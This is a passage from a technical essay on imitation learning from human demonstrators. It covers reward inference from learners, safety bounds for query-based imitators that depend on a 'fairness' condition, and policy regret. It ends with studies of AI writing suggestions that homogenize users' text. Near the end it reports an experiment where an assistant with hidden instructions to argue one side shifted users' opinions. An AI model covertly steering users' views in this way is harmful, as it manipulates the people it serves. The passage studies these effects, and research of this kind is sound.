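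An observer with a slightly wrong model of learning fared better. The simulated learners have a parameter, from 0 to 1, that sets how much a later reward changes their estimates of earlier actions. When its true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. That is five times the starting probability, though an observer at 20% still puts 80% on other rewards.

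A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than a settled expert. Giles and Chan compare demonstrations to answers. A settled demonstrator repeatedly answers one question, how best to do the task, while a learner gives weaker answers to many different questions, because each change in her behavior is a reaction to whatever just happened. In small random environments, a single demonstration by a learner carried less information than one by a settled demonstrator, but 200 demonstrations by a learner carried more in total than 200 by a settled demonstrator.

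#### Improvement as evidence

The apple example relies on a reaction to a single outcome. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, show how much one round of improvement can reveal. They assume that the learner goes from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that favors actions in proportion to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. Here $Q$ is an action's long-run value if she carries on with $\pi_1$ afterwards, including a bonus for keeping her choices varied, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that bonus. The following reward then explains the change:

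$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big]$$

The first term reflects that she came to favor actions with high long-run value. The second subtracts the part of that value that comes from later steps, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. The result can differ from her true reward, but only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged.

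In a small grid world, the learner's first policy was random and scored −19.7. One improvement raised her score to 0.72. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

Given only samples of the learner's behavior, the observer still beat three of four kinds of learner in the grid, although it had the wrong value of $\alpha$ for all of them. It also beat the learner on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it ended up performing worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early on that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

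The method assumes that later behavior is better. The sales representative who began to cut corners under the new commission plan violates this assumption. An observer that modeled her as a learner would conclude that she had learned that cutting corners is better.

Later work requires other knowledge of the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer can see the parameters of each successive policy, which is impossible with a human learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the learner's actions and the situations she acts in, but assumes that she updates by a standard gradient rule whose step size the observer knows.

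These methods also lose the guarantee that made imitation attractive. They allow the demonstrator's behavior to change but assume that her reward stays fixed. An observer that outperforms her must do things she didn't do. Cohen and colleagues proved that their imitator is unlikely to cause an event that she would rarely cause, but a system that maximizes an inferred reward has no such limit. If the inferred reward omits the harm of leaking one client's prices to another, the system may leak them, even if she never would have.

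### When the model of learning is wrong

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person who is still learning what she likes. In each round she requests one of several options, the robot decides which one she gets, and only she sees how good it was, so her requests are the robot's only evidence of what she likes.

If she already knows her preferences and makes only random errors, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes, no matter how long they interact. If she is still learning her preferences, a robot following the same rule can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose she always requests the option that has given her the best results so far, and the better of two options gives a poor result the first time. She then asks for the other one, the robot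 keeps supplying it, and she never gets the experience that would change her mind.

Chan and colleagues simulated five learning strategies over 50 rounds with four options. They trained a robot to help each kind of learner and another to help a person who already knows the best option, then paired every robot with every learner. The table shows how much each robot added to the total reward compared with the learner choosing alone.

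| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows | Worst result with a wrong model of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly what has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 |
| The same again after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| Options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 |
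| By a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that even a wrong model of learning is generally better than none. But for three of the five learners they tested, at least one wrong model did more harm than assuming the demonstrator had nothing left to learn. Giles and Chan found more robustness to wrong models, but they varied only one parameter within a single family of learners, whereas the five-learner experiment changed the whole learning strategy. With real people, engineers would have to guess both the strategy and its parameters.

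A person who repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss learns poorly on her own because she keeps leaving good options. But the robot helped her most, because it can tell from each request whether the previous option paid off. With help, she fell a total of 3.5 short of always having the best option, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best strategy without help. The robot's help depends on how clearly her choices reflect her experience, which has little to do with how well she learns.

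### Copying the way someone learns

An imitator can also copy the learning itself. A learning rule is a fixed function of the history, as the chain-rule argument showed, so ordinary imitation can in principle reproduce it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this with a reinforcement learning program as the demonstrator. The researchers ran the program from scratch on many tasks and saved every action, observation and reward as it improved. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each action from the preceding history.

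The loss is the same as in behavior cloning, except that the situation now includes earlier episodes. In one task, a player must find a hidden goal in a dark 9 by 9 room within 20 steps, and then tries again. The trained network improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks, without changes to its weights. An otherwise identical network trained only on expert records did poorly on a test with ten slot machines, because those records did not show anyone learning.

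The network must see a history long enough to show progress. Laskin and colleagues argue that earlier systems failed to improve partly because the history they saw was too short. With a short history, a beginner's attempt and an expert's can look alike, so the best prediction is a mixture of the two, as with the driver's pooled laps.

The copy was also inexact, because it needed less experience to learn than the program it imitated. That is an advantage for solving tasks, but an error for predicting what the demonstrator would do at a given stage.

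#### The guarantee for transformers

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, provide a theorem for this kind of training. One algorithm acts and produces the records, and a second, the demonstrator, supplies the action to copy at each step. The demonstrator may know things that the record up to that step doesn't contain, such as the true nature of the task $M$ or the rest of the record $D_T$. If the class of transformers contains a good enough match, the trained network approaches

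$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(\cdot\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Alg}_E^t(\cdot\mid D_T,M)\,\big|\,D_{t-1},s_t\big]$$

which is the demonstrator's expected choice, given the record so far $D_{t-1}$ and the current situation $s_t$. If the demonstrator uses only the record, this is exactly her learning rule. If she relies on anything else, the network learns an average over whatever it can't see.

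The error grows with the complexity of the network and with a factor that measures how differently the two algorithms act. For algorithms 1 and 2 it is

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E_{D_T\sim 1}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathrm{Alg}_1(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_2(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right]$$

When the demonstrator produces her own records, the two algorithms are the same and the factor is 1. Otherwise the factor can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If one algorithm picks an option with probability 0.6 and the other picks it with probability 0.5 at every step, the factor is multiplied by 1.04 each step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and $10^{17}$ after 1,000.

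The training labels don't have to be the actions the learner took at the time. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a model on the best action for each task and prove that it can learn faster than the algorithms that generated the data. For a person, the closest equivalent would be to have the representative answer her first week's emails again after three years. An imitator trained on those answers would skip her learning and try to predict from a short record how she would eventually answer.

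#### Changing environments

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to tasks whose rewards change during the run. They show that a transformer can imitate an algorithm that limits itself to recent data and restarts when it detects a change. Leaving out logarithms, its dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of the order of

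$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\;\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\right\}$$

where $J$ counts the changes in the rewards and $\Delta$ is their total size. This matches the best rate that any method can achieve. The regret here concerns reward and not likeness to the demonstrator, and the demonstrator is one fixed algorithm throughout.

To guarantee this rate, Chen and colleagues require at least about $T^3\log T$ independent records. The requirement grows with the cube of $T$ because the training error adds roughly $T^2/\sqrt N$ to the regret for $N$ records, and this term has to fall to $\sqrt T$. For 1,000 rounds, ignoring the constant, that is about 7 billion records. The requirement is probably far stricter than necessary, since in their experiments a model trained on 100,000 samples performed about as well as the algorithms designed for the task.

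### One history per person

Even 100,000 is far more than any person can supply. Laskin and colleagues could wipe their program's memory and restart it on each new task, but the representative starts her second year on the job with everything she learned in the first. She provides one learning history, and nobody can rerun it to see what she would have done if a different client had left. Cutting her career into pieces gives more records, but they aren't independent.

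A company can instead pool the histories of its staff. If it has 50 representatives and the $T^3\log T$ rule holds with a constant of 1, their histories are enough for a run of three emails. The experiments suggest that the rule is too strict, but pooling also changes what the imitator learns. In the framework of Lin and colleagues, the differences between people can count as part of the unknown task $M$. The trained network then approaches the average choice of all the people who would have produced the same record so far.

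Suppose half of the representatives who refuse every discount in their first month start granting discounts after losing a client, and the other half never do. For a new colleague who also refuses every discount in her first month, the imitator predicts a 50% chance that she will start granting them after her first loss, which is wrong for both kinds of representative. Her later answers would show which kind she is, but the imitator has none of them just after the loss, when they would help most.

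The kidney studies give some reason to doubt that people all learn in much the same way, so the pooled average may not be close to each of them.

None of the experiments in this section involved human learners. Giles and Chan used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward or learning rule, so there is nothing to check the inference against. An experimenter could partly solve this by paying volunteers according to a hidden rule and testing whether the observer recovers it from their choices. That would work for an hour-long game, but in the case of the representative's discounts, the same emails fit both a person who has learned what clients will accept and a person who has stopped caring about the margin.

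## What breaks when the demonstrator treats the imitator's actions differently from her own?

The demonstrator sees what the imitator does and may respond to it. Suppose the system grants a client a 20% discount, the client comes back for 30%, and the sales representative takes over and refuses. She may refuse because the client has already had one discount, in which case she would also have refused if she had granted the 20% herself. Or she may refuse because she thinks the system is too lenient and wants to make up for it, in which case her refusal depends on who granted the first discount.

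A policy that depends on the whole history easily covers the demonstrator's reactions to what happened, since the discount is in the history like any other event. It can cover her reactions to who caused it only if the history also includes the query record, which shows which actions were hers and which were the imitator's. Cohen and colleagues include this record, so Theorems 1 to 3 hold for both kinds of reaction. Two stronger theorems, about how events unfold, hold only for reactions to what happened.

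### The fairness condition

Cohen and colleagues call a demonstrator *fair* if her policy ignores the query record. For any two histories $h$ and $h'$ that contain the same actions and observations, a fair demonstrator has

$$\pi^d(a\mid h)=\pi^d(a\mid h')$$

even if she wrote every email in $h$ and the imitator wrote every email in $h'$. The environment has to be fair too. A client's reply may depend on what an email says, but it may not depend on whether a person or the system wrote it.

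| What the representative does | Fair? |
|---|---|
| Stops giving discounts for a month after a client abuses one, whoever granted it | Yes |
| Stops giving discounts only after a client abuses one that the system granted | No |
| Rereads a whole thread whenever the client has complained | Yes |
| Skims a thread if the system has handled it so far | No |
| Writes worse emails the longer it is since she last wrote one herself | No |

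The last row is unfair even though she may have no opinion about the system, because fairness depends on whether she would behave differently if the same emails had come from her.

### What fairness adds to the guarantee

Theorem 3 bounds the imitator's errors at each step given the history so far, but that history may be one the demonstrator would never have produced. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare two complete runs. Let $P^d$ be the probability of events when the demonstrator chooses every action, and $P^i$ their probability when the imitator acts and sometimes queries her. As before, $E$ is the event that her true policy always stays in the imitator's top set.

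Under $E$, as in the proof of Theorem 3, the imitator's own probability for an action never exceeds hers. Adding the queries, which have probability $\theta$ and let her pick the action, gives

$$\pi^i(a\mid h)+\theta(h)\,\pi^d(a\mid h)\;\le\;\big(1+\theta(h)\big)\,\pi^d(a\mid h)$$

At any step, the combined system is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as the demonstrator to take a given action. These factors multiply over $t$ steps, so a sequence of emails and replies is at most $\prod_k(1+\theta_k)$ times as likely under $P^i$ as under $P^d$. The product grows slowly once queries are rare.

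That multiplication requires fairness. On the right-hand side above, $\pi^d$ responds to a history in which the imitator wrote most of the emails, whereas in the run that defines $P^d$, the demonstrator wrote all of them. Her two action probabilities cancel only if she would act the same way in both cases, and the probabilities of the clients' replies cancel only if the clients would too.

Theorem 4 then bounds the KL divergence between the two runs over the first $t$ steps. With $S$ as defined for Theorem 1,

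$$\mathrm{KL}_t\big(P^i(\cdot\mid E)\,\big\|\,P^d(\cdot\mid E)\big)\;\le\;\frac{S^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{\big(1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)\big)^2}-\ln\!\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}\Big)$$

The total may grow forever, but the average per step goes to zero. The divergence is measured in the stricter direction, so the imitator would cause no event that the demonstrator wouldn't, though she may cause some that it wouldn't.

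Theorem 5 applies the same reasoning to a single bad event $B$, such as a leak of confidential prices. Cohen and colleagues state it as an upper bound on the imitator's probability, but an inequality from their proof is easier to read. Writing $p$ for $P^i(B\cap E)$,

$$P^d(B)\;\ge\;p\,\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t^2S}{p}\right)^{1/3}\right]$$

If the event has a noticeable probability $p$ under the imitator, it must have at least some probability under her.

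The exponential makes that "some" very small. Even in a very favorable case, with two actions, a prior weight of 1/2 on the true policy and $\alpha=0.01$, $S=1.2\times10^8$. The bound then guarantees that an event has a probability of at most 1% over 1,000 steps only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-99{,}000}$. Theorem 4 is similarly loose here. The divergence per step can't exceed $\ln 2\approx0.7$, because the system is at most twice as likely as she is to take any action, and Theorem 4's bound falls below that only after some 400 million steps. In practice, then, Theorem 5 gives a strong guarantee only for things she would never do. The imitator never does them either as long as $E$ holds, and by Theorem 2, $E$ fails with probability at most 2% in this example.

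#### An accurate copy of an unfair person

An unfair demonstrator can remove this protection while Theorems 1 to 3 still hold. Suppose every email includes a price sheet. If the representative wrote the previous email in the thread, she checks the sheet and never attaches another client's. If the system wrote that email, she assumes the right sheet is already there, and one time in a hundred it is another client's.

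If she had handled every thread alone, the probability of a leak would have been zero. But the imitator has learned her habits well and seldom queries her, so nearly every email follows one of its own, and it attaches the wrong sheet at her rate of 1%. Over 1,000 emails that makes about ten leaks, and the chance of none is 0.004%. This is consistent with Theorem 3, since at each step the imitator does what she would do given that record. The proof of Theorem 5 fails because it needs a ratio to be at most $1+\theta$, and here that ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.

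Mild unfairness does limited damage per step, but the damage compounds. Suppose that, whatever the query record, the demonstrator is never more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely to take an action as she would be if every earlier action had been hers. Repeating the proof with this extra factor multiplies $P^d(B)$ in the bound by up to $(1+\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, that factor is about 21,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million probability to 2%. The divergence per step no longer goes to zero and may settle at about $\varepsilon$. But an event with probability zero still has probability zero, whatever the factor. For safety, whether she starts doing things she never did before therefore matters more than how much her habits shift when the machine is involved.

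### How a demonstrator becomes unfair

Loss of skill is the most awkward case because the imitator's success causes it. Theorem 1 guarantees that queries become rare, so a demonstrator gets less and less practice if she only writes when queried. Suppose she makes a mistake in 1% of emails when she writes every day and in 5% when she writes once a month. An imitator that learns from her monthly answers approaches a 5% error rate, while the rate stays at 1% in the comparison run, where she does all the work.

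Other violations are deliberate and often sensible. A busy representative may correct only large errors. Suppose she would offer a 10% discount on her own, but accepts any draft within five points of that. If the system drafts 14%, she lets it stand, and the company logs the system's choice as hers. Retraining on that log won't bring the system any closer to 10%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, work out what a tolerance of this kind does to a learner in the ordinary setting of repeated episodes. The demonstrator takes over only when the learner's action would cost more than a threshold $p$ in long-run value. If $\epsilon_b$ is the learner's error rate on the steps where the two differ, $H$ the length of an episode and $\delta$ the share of steps where the demonstrator steps in, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most

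$$pH+\delta\,\epsilon_b H^2$$

With a threshold of $p=0$, she takes over the whole time, $\delta$ is 1, and the bound is the quadratic one of behavior cloning. For 20 emails per thread and an error rate of 0.01, that is 4. If a threshold of 0.01 cuts her interventions to 5% of steps, the bound falls to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. So ignoring small errors can help a good deal, but in the finite-data version of the bound, only the second term shrinks as data accumulate. The first, $pH$, comes from the errors she decided to overlook, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. Liu and colleagues can calculate with $p$ because a fixed criterion decides when the demonstrator takes over. They regard people's own decisions about when to step in as unreliable, and nobody knows a person's threshold or whether it rises as she comes to trust the system.

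A demonstrator may also choose her examples in order to teach. In the framework of Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, she looks at the learner's current policy before each demonstration. Every demonstration is a genuine run of her own policy, but she picks the one that will move the learner furthest in the right direction, so it is not a random sample of what she does. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, use a simple rule for the choice, which is to show the example with the highest ratio

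$$\frac{\text{probability under her policy}}{\text{probability under the learner's current policy}}$$

Suppose the representative agrees to one discount request in ten, and the system so far agrees to one in fifty. The ratio of her probability to the system's is 0.1/0.02 = 5 for an agreement and 0.9/0.98 ≈ 0.92 for a refusal. So she should show the system an agreement, even though nine out of ten of her real replies are refusals.

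Both groups find that such teaching makes learning much faster in a simulated driving task. It works there because the demonstrator keeps watching the learner. If the learner starts to agree too often, the ratio then favors refusals, and she switches to them. An imitator that mistakes her examples for ordinary behavior gets no such correction. Suppose she ordinarily agrees with probability 0.1, and the imitator also considers the hypothesis that she agrees with probability 0.6. If she agrees ten times in a row because those examples are instructive, the evidence favors the wrong hypothesis by a factor of $6^{10}$, about 60 million.

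If the demonstrator teaches while answering real queries, the imitator learns her teaching behavior as part of her policy, because her policy is defined as whatever she does when queried. It will then give actual clients discounts that she would give only as a lesson.

#### Praise that depends on the learner

The clearest experimental evidence that people respond to the learner, and not only to its current action, comes from a study of feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same detour around the green squares. After each step, the worker moved a slider between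 −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

The workers rated the first step of that last route at 9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the first group differed reliably from the others, and individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in the groups reported. Still, on average, workers praised the step when the dog had been bad and punished the same step when it had been alright or good.

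In one sense this is a reaction to what happened, since the dog's earlier routes are part of the history. But praising an improvement only makes sense if the same learner took both routes. If the workers had walked the first two rounds themselves, they would have learned nothing about the dog's progress from the third. The experiment didn't test this case, so it doesn't show how much difference it would make.

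MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that human feedback follows the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, a learner that always takes the worst one gets +1 for trying the middle one. A learner that always takes the best one gets −1 for trying the middle one and 0 for continuing to take the best. This would fit earlier findings that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, though tiredness could also explain them. A system that treats feedback as a fixed rating of the action can unlearn a behavior when the praise fades, as MacGlashan and colleagues show in a case involving TAMER, an earlier method of this kind. Their own algorithm accounts for how feedback depends on the learner's current behavior, and it converges to a local optimum if the feedback really has this form.

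An imitator can use the same approach, because its candidate policies may take the query record as an input. It can then predict that she will be careless after the system's emails and careful after her own. A helper needs this if it has to anticipate her. It doesn't help with Theorems 4 and 5, which compare against a run in which the imitator never took part.

### A lasting mood is enough

A person can fail the fairness condition without paying attention to who acted. The example below is the simplest case. It follows from the definitions already given, not from any calculation by Cohen and colleagues.

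Suppose the representative is in one of two moods, and the imitator isn't told which. In mood A she always quotes prices with tax, and in mood B she always quotes them without it. Each mood is equally likely at the start, and it doesn't change afterward. Clients accept either kind of quote, but a mixture would mislead them.

Her policy as a function of the history is the average over moods given earlier, with the weights

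$$P(m\mid h)\;\propto\;P(m)\prod_{k:\,q_k=1}\pi_m(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

Here $q_k=1$ means that she chose the action at step $k$. Only those steps count, because the imitator's emails are no evidence of her mood. If the record contains one quote with tax, the probability that her next quote includes tax is 1 if she wrote the first one, but still 1/2 if the imitator did. The averaged policy therefore depends on the query record, which makes it unfair, even though in either mood she would act the same whoever wrote the quote.

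Now let the imitator's class contain only this averaged policy. Realizability holds, since the policy is exactly right about her given what the record contains. With only one candidate, there can be no disagreement, so the imitator never queries her, though her answers would have settled the matter. It includes tax with probability 1/2 in each email independently. Theorem 1 holds because there are no queries, Theorem 2 because the true policy is always in the top set, and Theorem 3 because the error is zero at every step. Yet the chance that ten of the imitator's emails include tax in some and omit it in others is 1 − 2/1,024, or 99.8%, while the chance is zero when she writes them.

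Adding one candidate per mood fixes this. Suppose "always with tax" and "always without" each have half the weight. They disagree completely on the first email, so the minimum over the top set is zero for both actions and the imitator is certain to query her. Her answer eliminates the wrong candidate, and from then on the imitator copies her without mixing the two policies. Each mood's policy is fair on its own, so Theorems 4 and 5 apply within whichever mood she is in. An event that never happens in either mood stays impossible as long as the policy for her true mood is in the top set.

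This works only if the moods last for the whole run, they are few enough that each has a prior weight well above $\alpha$, and her policy within each mood is fair. Splitting the weight among ten moods and lowering $\alpha$ to match multiplies $S$ by $10^4$.

The repair fails if the mood keeps changing, for example if it switches with probability 1% at each email. Neither "always with tax" nor "always without" is then true of her, and no prior covers every sequence of switches in an endless run. The averaged policy can still be used as the only candidate, but it has the same flaw as before. The imitator then never queries and mixes its quotes in 99.8% of ten-email stretches, while she mixes hers in 8.6%.

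Asking more often also conflicts with the guarantee. The chance that she is in the same mood $n$ emails after an answer is $(1+0.98^n)/2$, which falls to 90% after 11 emails and 57% after 100. To stay 90% sure of her mood, the imitator has to ask about every eleventh email forever, but under Theorem 1 queries die out.

Alternatively, an imitator could ignore her actual mood and treat its own past emails as if she had written them. After including tax once, it would infer mood A and keep including tax, switching about once in 100 emails. If it never queries her, its run has exactly the same distribution as hers. Behavior cloning on recorded threads does this automatically, because the demonstrator wrote every email in its training data and it treats its own emails the same way. But if the system also queries her during the run, her actual mood may differ from the one it inferred, and the client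 then gets a mixture of the two.

### When the comparison run would have gone differently

The same problem arises in online learning theory. The regret in DAgger's guarantee compares the imitator with an alternative policy on the same labels. If those labels depend on the imitator's earlier actions, the alternative policy would have received different labels.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make this precise for a learner that picks an action $X_t$ in each round and suffers a loss $f_t$, which may depend on all its actions so far. The usual regret against a fixed action $y$ is

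$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

The second term describes an impossible situation, in which the other party responds to the learner's past actions while the learner has secretly been playing $y$. They propose *policy regret* instead, which lets the other party respond to the alternative:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

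For example, suppose the representative reads the system's first draft and, if it is curt, rejects every later draft unread. A system that starts with a curt draft half the time can expect about 500 rejections in 1,000 drafts. Its usual regret is zero, because once she has stopped reading, she would have rejected any other draft too. Its policy regret is about 500, because a system that was always polite would have had no rejections. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is some opponent of this kind against whom its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also point out that a learner can achieve low usual regret by provoking the other party into making every alternative look as bad as the learner's own choices. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that the usual regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

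Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 3 compares the imitator with the demonstrator on the history that actually occurred, as the usual regret does. Their Theorems 4 and 5 compare two separate runs, as policy regret does, and need fairness to make the runs comparable.

Policy regret can stay low if the other party forgets. Suppose the representative's annoyance depends only on the last $m$ drafts. The learner can then keep the same style for a block of $\tau$ drafts, longer than her memory, and update once per block on the average result. If its ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, its policy regret is at most

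$$\tau R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

where the middle term pays for the start of each block, when she is still reacting to the previous style. Suppose $R(J)=\sqrt J$, her memory is five drafts and $\tau$ is the cube root of $T$. The bound is then about 0.28 per draft after 10,000 drafts and 0.06 after a million. So a grudge that lasts a week is a manageable cost, and one that lasts a career puts her back in the impossible case. It also means that a demonstrator's reactions have to play out before the system learns from them, which slows learning down.

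Clients can respond as well. They may have learned that the representative always asks for proof when someone claims a better offer from a competitor, so nobody makes false claims to her. An imitator trained on her records would then see no false claims and may never learn to ask for proof. It sells exactly as much as she does while the clients behave as before, but it may give in when one of them tries a false claim. In work on multi-agent imitation, Jingwu Tang and colleagues (2024) show that an imitator can match the demonstrator's value exactly and still leave the other parties with an arbitrarily large incentive to deviate. The clients in this example may be fair in the sense of Cohen and colleagues, since they react to what the system does. The fault lies in the training record, which never shows how the representative responds to a false claim. A system that queries her when it meets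 an unfamiliar claim avoids this fault, as long as its candidates make different predictions about what she would do.

### Hiding from the demonstrator who acted

Blinding is the obvious remedy for unfairness. If the representative can't tell whether she or the system wrote each email in a thread, her reply can't depend on who wrote it. The company could strip the names from each thread, route queries to her at random, and never announce when the system takes over a client.

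This works best where many people share the job and nobody remembers individual threads. A single demonstrator will often recognize her own emails, particularly if she writes only a few. Sending her threads that a colleague began can avoid this, but then the comparison run includes the colleague's policy as well as hers.

Blinding also does little about some of the causes above. If a demonstrator has lost skill through lack of practice, hiding who has been doing the work won't restore it. Blinding doesn't help in the hidden mood example either, because the demonstrator there never looked at the query record. The dependence arose because her own emails are evidence about her and the system's are not.

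When blinding works, it prevents useful behavior as well as harmful behavior. The demonstrator can no longer choose examples to fit what the system still has to learn, praise its progress or save her effort for its worst mistakes, all of which made learning faster in the studies of teaching. She also can't watch for errors that machines make and people don't. Most companies would want the person overseeing a new system to trust it less than she trusts herself, which is unfair in the technical sense because she would be treating its actions differently from her own.

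In DAgger, the demonstrator also gets no direct feedback from the system while she labels, which Liu and colleagues argue is very likely to make her labels worse. A blinded demonstrator answering one email in the middle of a thread is in a similar position.

Blinding is impossible in many jobs. A driver knows whether her own hands are turning the wheel, and the operator of a robot arm can feel it start to move by itself. The environment's responses also must not depend on who acted, so a company that tells its clients when they are dealing with a machine gives up fairness on the clients' side, even if it hides this from its staff.

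A cheaper alternative is to measure how unfair she is. The company could show her threads written by others, label a random half of them as the system's work, and compare her replies. If she makes some choice 50% of the time under one label and 40% under the other, about 390 threads with each label give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. That would give a rough idea of $\varepsilon$ for common choices. The test should also catch the leak in the price-sheet example, which went from never to one in a hundred, because she would attach the wrong sheet about four times in 390 threads. If the rate were one in 10,000, the test would most likely show no leaks, but a system handling a million emails a year would still send out about 100 wrong price sheets.

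## Do people change when an AI predicts or copies them, and where does that lead?

An AI system can also change a demonstrator by repeatedly suggesting words to her. If it offers "Kind regards" at the end of every email, the sales representative may use that phrase more often and may eventually type it unprompted. She then becomes easier to predict, even if the system has learned nothing new about her.

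Researchers have run experiments on several such systems, including some that imitate people and others that advise them. Both kinds can change how their users behave, but an imitator may later train on the behavior it has changed.

| System | Where its output comes from | Role | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard that offers the next word | Captions that other people wrote | Imitates | Text written with the tool |
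| Autocomplete for short essays | A general language model that continues the user's text | Imitates | Text written with the tool |
| Writing assistant with a fixed opinion | A language model with hidden instructions to argue one side | Advises | Text written with the tool, and opinions afterwards |
| Neural network that judges faces | Other people's answers to the same task | Imitates | Answers people gave before seeing the network's |
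| Polyp detector for colonoscopies | Software that looks for growths in the video | Advises | Detection without the tool |
| Go program | Games against itself | Advises | Moves in professional games |

Some of these systems imitate people in general, but none copies its own user, so they provide only indirect evidence about tools that learn one person's habits.

### Writing with suggestions

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people used their phones to write captions for twelve images each. For four captions the keyboard always offered three possible next words, for four it offered them only when its confidence was high, and for four it offered none. The suggestions came from a neural network trained on other people's captions. A word counted as predictable if the network would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter,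 whether or not suggestions were on.

Captions contained an average of 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 with constant suggestions, a difference of 1.1 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.6). The share of predictable words rose from 55% to 61%. The network was the same in both cases, so its apparent accuracy rose only because people wrote differently.

Arnold and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. A writer may substitute a word, such as "man" for "hitter", or skip one. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would at least once have suggested a word one position before the writer used it. Skipping fits their finding that captions were shorter with suggestions, even though suggestions save typing. They warn against assuming that commercial keyboards have effects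 of the same size. In his dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared 60 people in India with 58 in the United States. Each person wrote about a favorite food, a public figure and a holiday, and wrote an email asking for leave. For 65 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused. On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans 19%. Because each suggestion contained several words, the accepted text made up 53% of the characters in the Indian texts and 42% in the American ones.

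The AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for texts written with them. For the leave emails, which mention few cultural details, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse.

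The statistics make this look more certain than it is, because the test of the rise in similarity treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. Some convergence is also almost inevitable when one model writes about half of everybody's text. The experiment doesn't show whether people would write differently the next day without the tool.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone, and the opinions in their posts moved by half a standard deviation.

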